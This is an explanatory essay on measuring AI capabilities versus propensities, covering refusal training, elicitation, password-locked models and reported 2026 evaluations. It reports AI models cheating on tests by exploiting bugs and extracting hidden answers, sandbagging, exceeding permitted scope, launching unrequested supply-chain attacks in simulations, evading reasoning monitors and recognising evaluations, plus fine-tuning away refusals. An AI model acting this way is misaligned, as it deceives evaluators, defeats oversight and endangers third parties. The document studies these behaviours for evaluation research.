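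Harding and Sharadin also warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts. If a model attempts only 10 of 1,000 sums and gets them all right, it scores 100 per cent on those it attempted. But a model that gets 74 per cent of sums right would also get 10 out of 10 about one time in twenty. The 10 sums may also have been the easiest. For example, a model could get a perfect score by replying "I don't know" to every sum that involved carrying a digit and getting the rest right.

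A negative result is weaker still, because evaluators can try only some of the possible background conditions. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes treating such verdicts as probabilities that account for other influences on performance. Suppose we give a 50 per cent chance that a model can do a task, and we think a model with the capability would refuse 80 per cent of the time and otherwise succeed. If the model fails once, the chance that it has the capability falls only to about 44 per cent.

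### A model that refuses

Developers often train models to refuse some requests using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, and the training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they prefer. After this training, a model that used to write hate speech on request rarely does.

Harding and Sharadin doubt that this training removes the capability. It changes the model little compared with the original training, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts get round it. What changes is how often the model attempts the task. We can write the chance that a model does what a user asks as

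P(does it) = P(attempts it) × P(succeeds, given that it attempts it).

A model that attempts 2 per cent of requests and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts completes 1.8 per cent of requests, the same share as a model that attempts 90 per cent and succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts. Refusal training lowers the attempt rate and usually leaves the success rate per attempt unchanged. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability depends on the success rate per attempt, so it implies that the first model has the capability and the second lacks it. They suggest that evaluators should often report the attempt rate too.

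We can call the reluctant model's ability masked, but the refusal differs from a filter in two ways. The refusal is part of the core function, so it belongs to the model and not to the background conditions. It also prevents the attempt, whereas a filter blocks the virus after the model has written it. In this respect, the model is more like someone who prefers not to swim, but will if asked in the right way, than like a swimmer with cramp.

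If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that it had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. This is Lehrer's problem of the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin are also unsure whether this conditional is definitely true or false of such a model, because their notion of trying is so minimal.

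The procedure also can't show whether a model that never attempts a task could do it, because it would discard every output and leave no successes or failures to count. If we counted a conditional as true whenever its "if" part never happens, a model that never attempted anything would be able to do everything. The definition therefore needs at least some attempts.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan hold that an agent can do something only if it has a practically available action that would lead to success. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing this requirement. For a language model, they propose measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model will produce one of the outputs that count as performing it. If no output counts as performing the action, it isn't available at all.

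This repair makes a measure of what a model can do depend partly on what it tends to do, because the probability that a model will produce a virus depends on how inclined it is to produce one. By the same reasoning, Crusoe would become less able to watch Wagner as his dislike of it grew. The problem is limited, because the definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, and a model that refuses most prompts may still be quite likely to comply with a few. But if a model resists every prompt, the repair treats its extreme reluctance as inability.

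Two models could refuse every prompt to write a virus even if only one of them had lost the information it needed to do so. Harding and Sharadin suggest telling such models apart by training them further. If a model starts to do a task after very little extra training, this is indirect evidence that it could already do it. On their view, the evidence is only indirect because the retrained model is a different model. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed for this training could indicate how hard the capability is to elicit.

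As with Lehrer's aversion, whether to hold the refusal fixed depends on why we are asking. A customer who can reach the model only through a website can't retrain it, so a refusal that no prompt can overcome limits what he can do with the model as much as missing knowledge would. Someone who has a copy of the model's parameters can retrain it, so we need to know what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

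### What if any prompt counts?

The definition requires success in only some set of background conditions, and a prompt is a background condition. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any procedure that turns a query into an input. A strategy could therefore use a calculator to work out each sum and then tell the model to repeat the answer, such as 57 for 23 + 34. The model would get every sum right even though the calculator did the adding.

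Harding and Sharadin reply that we should consider only the conditions in which the model's output is directed at the task. Whether their test detects the trick depends on how we apply it. The model passes if we change the sum and let the strategy write a new input, because the answer changes as it should, and if we reword the question, because the answer stays the same. But if we keep the sum and change only the number to be repeated, the model gives the new number, which shows that it was copying. An evaluator therefore has to think of the rival explanation before she can test for it. Harding and Sharadin admit that this takes work, especially when a company keeps its training data secret and nobody else can check what the model may have memorised.

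Following instructions in a prompt is harder to judge than copying from it. Suppose a prompt contains a page of instructions for long multiplication, and the model follows them correctly for any pair of numbers. Its output is directed at multiplying and it succeeds, so by the definition it can multiply. This seems acceptable, since we would say the same of a child following a method on a card. But a long enough prompt could supply most of the expertise for almost any task, so anyone who reports that a model can do something should also report what the prompt contributed.

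The definition also counts any prompt that works but that nobody knows, just as the act-based analysis counted the form that the tenant had never heard of. Harding and Sharadin let evaluators narrow the question to a particular deployment. On a public website, the user controls the prompt but not the hidden instructions or the filters, so only the prompt should vary. In some customer-service systems, users can choose only from a fixed menu of questions, so even the prompt stays fixed.

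Restricting prompts further can make a comparison between models unfair, because a prompt may suit one model better than another. Giving every model the same prompt can be like testing two people's eyesight with the same pair of glasses. One recommendation is to find the conditions in which each model does best.

Some rival definitions use an average instead. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when a model's average performance across a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so after small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training. Jo and Wilson also average over the natural ways of phrasing a question, assuming that the effects of phrasing cancel out.

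A model's best score across different phrasings of a problem can be much higher than its average. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of problems with one of 20 equally common phrasings and 10 per cent with each of the others. Its best score is 95 per cent, but its average is (95 + 19 × 10)/20, or about 14 per cent. An ordinary user can expect the average, while someone who searches for the right phrasing could get the best score, which is closer to what the model could bring about if its output were directed at the task.

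*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes results easy to check and avoids any claim about what the system intends. But a model that refuses throughout the protocol then counts as lacking the capability under that protocol, even if another prompt would easily reveal it. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what the model could do under other conditions.

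### Difficulty and incentive

Voudouris and colleagues instead treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions. The effects of a capability vary with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum. The effects of a propensity vary with incentives, such as a sign that someone is monitoring the conversation or a user's claim to have a good reason for a request.

They write the probability of a behaviour v as

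p(v | π, θ),

where π describes the situation and θ the relevant properties of the system. To measure a disposition, evaluators should first form a hypothesis about which features of the situation matter. They should then measure those features without using the system's own results, vary them while holding the system fixed, and record how the probability of v changes.

This approach measures a capability as a curve showing how performance changes with difficulty. A model might get 99 per cent of sums right with two-digit numbers, 80 per cent with five digits and 10 per cent with ten. A single score would hide this, because it would depend on how many long sums the test included. Voudouris and colleagues compare such a score to dipping eight objects, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, in a cup of tea, finding that five react, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5 per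 cent.

They also criticise searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. A few successes show that the behaviour is possible, but not how readily the model would behave that way in other situations. This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure a propensity, but it is weaker against Harding and Sharadin, who need only one suitable set of conditions to show that a capability exists.

Voudouris and colleagues hold that capabilities and propensities are conceptually independent, which seems right. But a model's behaviour usually depends on both. If a model refuses every request for a virus, its success rate is zero however simple or complicated the virus is, so we can't infer its skill from how its success rate varies with difficulty. They suggest measuring performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking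 it. Extrapolating requires a theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI models, and they acknowledge that no mature one exists yet.

Some features of a situation are both demands and incentives. If a user explains that she needs code to test her own company's security, and describes the company's network, the explanation may make the model more willing to help and make the task easier. Varying the explanation would then change both the chance that the model attempts the task and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

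Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from propensities by how they affect success. More of a capability never hurts, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. In their example, a system has to pick the best of three options, which are $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third, but a system that is too cautious will choose the first and a reckless one will choose the third.

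Their model of capability is a standard one from educational testing. If θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the question and a > 0 a number that sets how steep the curve is, then

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This rises from 0 towards 1 as θ increases, and equals 1/2 when θ = b. For a propensity, they use a band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

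Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and A is chosen so that the probability reaches 1 in the middle of the band. The curve is also steeper when the band is narrow. If u is infinite, the second σ equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on six families of language models, which they pushed towards and away from propensities such as risk aversion. They used easy questions so that a lack of skill wouldn't look like a propensity. The propensities they estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone.

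These results are useful, but the shape of the curve can't define the difference between a capability and a propensity. If the task is to write a virus, being more willing to write one never makes a model less likely to succeed, so willingness would have the same kind of curve as a capability. The distinction between demands and incentives handles this case better, because giving the model a reason to comply changes its willingness without necessarily making the virus easier to write.

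*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how evaluators can use instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity. On Harding and Sharadin's account, those instructions are background conditions. Suppose a model chooses a guaranteed $10 by default but reliably picks the best gamble when told to be less cautious. It was already able to pick the best gamble, as long as the instructions don't reveal the answer.

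## How do evaluators estimate what a model could do if it were trying?

Evaluators estimate what a language model could do by getting it to pursue a task and measuring how well it does. They use elicitation, which means changing the model's prompts, tools or training so that it shows the best performance it is capable of. They have to test the model because they have no rules for working out what it would produce if it pursued a task that it usually refuses or does badly. A researcher measuring a shareholder's power does have such rules, and can suppose that the shareholder votes the other way and work out the result from the company's rules.

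Evaluators use elicitation, such as prompting or training, as a practical substitute for giving an agent a different wish. The local-miracle approach changes the wish and little else, but elicitation is less precise. A prompt can contain hints as well as a request, and training that makes a model more willing to do a task can also make it better at the task.

### From a better prompt to retraining

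The simplest method is to improve the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. An instruction to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary isn't.

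Evaluators can also give the model tools or let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A darts player who hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws has a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once if she throws a thousand darts. But extra attempts mainly help people who can recognise a success. A burglar trying combinations knows when the safe opens, but a patient who gets a thousand different diagnoses from a model doesn't know which to believe.

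A developer can go further and train a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. This comes closest to the change of wish in the two-part definition, because it makes the model more willing to comply in general and, if the training goes well, barely changes its skills.

The most powerful method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on tasks of the same kind. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

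| Method | What the evaluator changes | Conditional it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The wording of the request | If a user asked in this way, the model would succeed |
| Tools and repeated attempts | The model's resources | If the model had these tools and k attempts, at least one attempt would succeed |
| Training without refusals | The model's willingness to comply | If the model went along with the request, it would succeed |
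| Fine-tuning on the task | Its willingness and perhaps its skill | If someone trained the model with this data and budget, it would succeed |

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Evaluators normally can't check whether elicitation has reached a model's true ability, because nobody knows what that ability is. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide their abilities in a known way. Each model learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers used the model's score with the password as the measure of its ability, then tried to recover that score by fine-tuning the model, without using the password.

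Researchers locked models on several kinds of task, including 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. For the programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate a model with 1 billion.

A few good demonstrations were often enough to remove the lock. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model can learn much less from a one-letter answer than from a whole program.

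Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If a new model is much better than its predecessor, training it to imitate the predecessor may hide the improvement.

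The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining what was wrong with faulty code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating the 1-billion-parameter model, which was so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. One of their methods used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. A model that answered correctly once in a million attempts would have about a 3 per cent chance of giving even one correct answer in that many.

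These results are from 2024 and involve small models. The researchers used simple password locks and had trained the models to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made the hidden abilities unusually easy to bring out. In a separate experiment with tiny models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo as locks added by fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

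Researchers also can't use a password to check whether elicitation would reach an ability that no one has yet brought out, because they can hide an ability only after they have seen it.

### Did the training reveal the ability or create it?

We know that a password-locked model had the ability before fine-tuning, but an ordinary model that improves after fine-tuning may have learned something new. With enough data and computing power, a developer can train a model to do many things it can't do now, just as the woman could learn to play the violin sonata if she had years to practise.

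Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to judge whether the training elicits a capability or creates one by asking what the model could practically produce beforehand. The training elicits a capability if it only makes behaviour the model could already produce more frequent, and creates one if it enables behaviour the model could not. They say "practically" because a language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, however tiny.

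A formula shows how much difference reweighting alone can make. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The distribution that best balances reward against the penalty is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is 0.1. The training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model was right once in a thousand attempts, the trained model is right about 96 per cent of the time. A large improvement can therefore come from behaviour the model already produced occasionally. But if a right answer required a long series of unlikely steps, so that its original probability was 10⁻²⁰, the trained model would still almost never give one.

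This suggests sampling the original model many times and looking for right answers, but the result depends on how many samples we take. In the example, a hundred attempts would probably include no right answer, while ten thousand almost certainly would. Li and Liu accept that what counts as within reach depends on the budget. A more serious problem is that a right answer may be a fluke. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random, would eventually answer any short sum correctly, but training it to add would still create a new ability.

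The amount of information a model absorbs from its training data offers another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it by recording how badly the model predicts each training example before learning from it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and L for the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

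EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where the sum covers all the training examples.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start by giving each answer a probability of 1/2, a loss of 1 bit per example, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits. If one improves all at once after ten examples, its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the other does so after 10,000 examples, its EDL is 9,000 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model learned so little from the data that it probably already had most of what it now uses.

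Donoway and colleagues explain that EDL reflects average performance, so what a model learns about rare inputs adds little to the total. Training may therefore have taught the model something important about a few unusual cases even when the EDL is small. Part of the total may also come from learning how to format answers. And no particular number of bits separates training that reveals an existing capability from training that creates a new one.

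Transfer to other tasks can give clearer evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on demonstrations from only one. This usually recovered performance on the other as well. Since a few hundred mathematics solutions can hardly teach a model to program, the model must already have had that ability.

A lack of transfer shows much less than transfer does about whether a model has hidden abilities. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on a subject they hadn't locked, the training did little to unlock the other subjects, even though the models still had the hidden abilities.

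The distinction between revealing an ability and creating it is therefore real but has no sharp boundary. Someone worried about misuse often doesn't need to settle which occurred. If anyone could get a model to do something dangerous with ten training examples and $50 of computing, it would matter little whether the training had revealed the ability or created it. If it took 100,000 examples and $5 million, few people could do it, even if the ability had been there all along. Reporting how performance rises with data and cost is more useful than judging whether the model already had the ability.

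### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

In 2025, before releasing the two open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated their performance for a stated budget. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it, so its refusals offer little protection. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and computer security (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

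The evaluators imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its performance on general tests stayed about the same. They then trained it further on biology questions with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

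Removing the refusals greatly raised scores on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model did better than the human experts. But the retrained model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had given it extra training for that task. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat the company's o3 model by one point on one and did worse on the other three.

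The original model had never refused computer security tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither the trained model nor o3 completed any tasks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which more training in security didn't fix.

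Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to have a 75 per cent chance of solving it. They note that an attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but probably not when breaking into a live system, where each failure could reveal the attack. The model would give these two attackers different amounts of power even if its chance of success per attempt were the same.

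According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses "High" for capabilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

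They also list ways they may have underestimated it. Their training sets were small and left out some important skills, and they used fairly simple tools. They didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They compared the model with rival open-weight models that they hadn't retrained, so they probably underestimated those models too.

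### When is the best result an upper bound?

Successful elicitation shows that a model can do at least as well as it did in testing. A developer deciding whether the model is safe to release also needs to know that it can't do much better, which requires a further argument.

To estimate what people could do by misusing a model, evaluators must be at least as good at bringing out its abilities as anyone who will later try. They therefore need to compare their own skill, time, data and money with those of the likely attackers. OpenAI's researchers could surely get more out of gpt-oss than a lone amateur could, but it is less clear that they could outdo a government with several years to work on it.

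The comparison also becomes out of date, because other people may publish better training methods or tools that could make a previously harmless model dangerous. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat its tests and withdraw the model if the results get worse, but it can't recall an open-weight model. The tests of gpt-oss are therefore better evidence of what attackers could have done with it in 2025 than of what they will be able to do with it later.

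Evaluators also have to consider how the model might behave once it is in use. It might do better there than it did in the tests because something in the real situation brings out an ability that the tests missed. Fine-tuning can guard against this if three conditions hold:

- Whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks, so that the training has something to correct.
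- The training rewards better performance, which requires graders who can recognise it or demonstrations as good as the model's own best work.
- The training actually corrects the problem, given the number of examples and attempts available.

A model that refuses only the most dangerous requests may keep refusing them after training if the training tasks include no such requests. Training can also fail to bring out a model's full ability on the tasks it practises, as happened with the password-locked models. Training them to imitate Llama 7B's answers didn't bring out their full ability because those answers were worse than what the models could produce with the password. Reinforcement learning did badly in mathematics because the model rarely found a right answer. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case evaluators would need separate evidence that their training had overcome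 this.

Even if all this holds, the evaluators have found only an upper limit on a test score. Many tests of dangerous abilities use harmless tasks as substitutes, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. Evaluators can infer a limit on what the model could do in reality from a low score only if the dangerous task requires at least as much of the same skill.

### Three figures for a model that cheats

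A model may also work hard during a test, but on something other than the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR is best known for its time horizons. It gives models a large set of software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The usual calculation assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. If t is the time a person needs and h the model's horizon, then

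P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t)),

where a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from educational testing again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

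| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks Sol completes by permitted means when it is free to cheat? |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long are the tasks it completes when it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long are the tasks it passes by any means? |

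The figures differ so much because they depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it properly twice, failing twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating runs are discarded, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The same ten runs can therefore put the task beyond the model's horizon, right at it or well within it.

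If the model hadn't cheated in those six runs, it might have failed them all or succeeded in them all, so its success rate would have been between 20 and 80 per cent. Similarly, Sol's runs are consistent with a horizon of roughly 11.3 to 270 hours, before accounting for chance. The lower figure applies if Sol cheated only on tasks it couldn't have solved properly, and the higher one if it could have solved every task on which it cheated.

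The 71-hour figure comes closest to what Sol could do if it tried to solve the tasks as intended. It excludes the cheating runs, just as Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that weren't attempts at the task. But this treats the remaining runs as typical. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are mostly on tasks it found easier, and the figure is too high. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval extends from 13 hours to more than a year.

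The figure of over 270 hours measures something like Sol's power over the test result. That power depends on the bugs in this set of tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Sol would write software for a customer who wanted it to work. The figure is also an unreliable measure of Sol's ability to pass by any means, because METR doesn't trust its tasks to measure horizons that long.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models in software and research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

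Sol's standing relative to other models also depends on how its cheating is counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours.

Evaluators could get a better estimate of what Sol can do without cheating by fixing the bugs in the test, stating the rules more clearly and running the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of Sol's cheating may have been a response to this particular test. New runs would replace guesses about the cheating runs with evidence, although a model might still find bugs the evaluators had missed.

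### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Cheating is one reason the best models have become harder to measure. Another is that they fail too few long tasks for evaluators to find the limits of their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, so that it can locate the model's ability between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

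A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if METR's figures for Sol were exact, we couldn't conclude that a horizon of 270 hours represents 24 times as much ability as one of 11.3 hours.

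In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

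These poor results are harder to interpret than a failure to write a working program. A developer can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming because a computer can check whether a program works. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research question is much harder, since experts may disagree about the choice or need months to find out whether it was good. Evaluators therefore can't easily use reinforcement learning, their most powerful method, on the tasks that need the most judgement. The models may be unable to design a useful evaluation, or they may have some ability to do so that nobody yet knows how to bring out.

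## Should AI evaluations measure what a system could do or what it does?

A bank could know exactly what an AI system is able to do and still not know what it will do with customers' accounts. Almost any employee could poison a colleague's coffee, but few employers worry about this because hardly any employee would. A careful laboratory still locks up its poisons because it can't know who will want to misuse them next year.

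AI evaluators can test a system's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do). In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested both.

### Attacks on request and attacks nobody requested

AISI tests ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. The Last Ones, the range in its April report, imitates the network of a small company with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

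Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also expected the model to do better with more computing power, since its results were still improving at the limit AISI had set. But AISI had explicitly told the model to attack and given it access to the network, so the result is no evidence about whether Mythos Preview would attack a network without being asked.

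AISI tested for that kind of conduct in September, using a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, then recorded whether the model attacked software projects outside the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the whole exercise was simulated. AISI switched off OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

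Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which was run on a smaller set of tests, never did. Language models simulated everything Astra dealt with, so its attacks didn't have to work on real software or get past real people. The figures are therefore better evidence of what Astra was inclined to do than of how well it could carry out a real attack.

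They are also averages over scenarios that AISI chose. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent). When AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, this fell to 4 of 49 (about 8 per cent). None of these numbers is an estimate of how often Astra would do such things in ordinary use.

A single run can provide evidence of both ability and conduct. In another exercise in 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs, giving the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI describes the incident as sustained action by AI agents against real people and organisations.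 Evaluators remove restrictions to measure ability, so to test a model safely they first need to know something about its conduct or contain it well.

Evaluators can also look for misconduct in the records of ability tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that all the models AISI checked had sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests by doing something forbidden or out of scope to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

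### Why measure what a system could do?

One reason to measure what a system could do is that its conduct can change after the test. Its developer may retrain it, a thief may copy it and remove its refusals, or a user may give it instructions that the evaluators never tried.

For example, OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out before they act, and found that Astra could evade this monitoring in some tests, mostly when the evaluators had instructed it to. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. If OpenAI had measured only how often Astra broke the rules, it would have missed an ability that could matter a great deal if someone else gave the instructions.

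However, some people can change a system's conduct much more easily than others. A customer who can't retrain the model has to look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past its safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of requests rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. That delay will stop many casual criminals, though not a determined one. The argument from changing conduct is therefore strongest when an attacker can retrain the model, and weaker when he can only talk to it.

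Good conduct in a test may also be a poor guide to conduct elsewhere. A model that misbehaves in an average of one run in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of behaving well in all 300 runs of a test. Over a million runs, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

Larger tests would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI counts a model's reasoning about how it is being graded or monitored only when the model writes it down, so the count may be too low. AISI also regards this as the main limitation of its September results. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real.

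The two available comparisons of Astra and Sol show how much the choice of test can matter. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol exceeded its scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. AISI found the opposite order. Each result may be right about its own scenarios, but a buyer who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other's scenarios.

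The evidence about their ability is more consistent. Astra did much better than Sol at exploiting software flaws in OpenAI's tests, and also did much better in a harder range that AISI built later. This is only one pair of models, but the results fit the idea that skill carries over from one test to another more reliably than restraint does.

Ability tests can have the same problem, because a model that recognises a test could fail on purpose. Evaluators call this sandbagging, and in December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect it. Retraining can sometimes overcome it, as it did with the password-locked models. A hidden inclination is harder to reveal by retraining, because training a model to misbehave doesn't show that it would have misbehaved before.

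### If it can't, it won't

The best argument for measuring ability is that a system can't cause a harm that is beyond its power, whatever it wants. Let g be a goal that the system might pursue, whether its own or one that a user gives it, and suppose its circumstances are fixed. Then

P(harm) = Σ P(g) × P(harm | g) ≤ the largest value of P(harm | g).

The limit on the right is the highest probability of the outcome that a skilled agent could achieve, as in the holiday draw. Unlike the left side, it doesn't depend on which goals are likely. If even a system trying to cause the harm would succeed no more than once in a million attempts, nobody has to know how likely it is to try.

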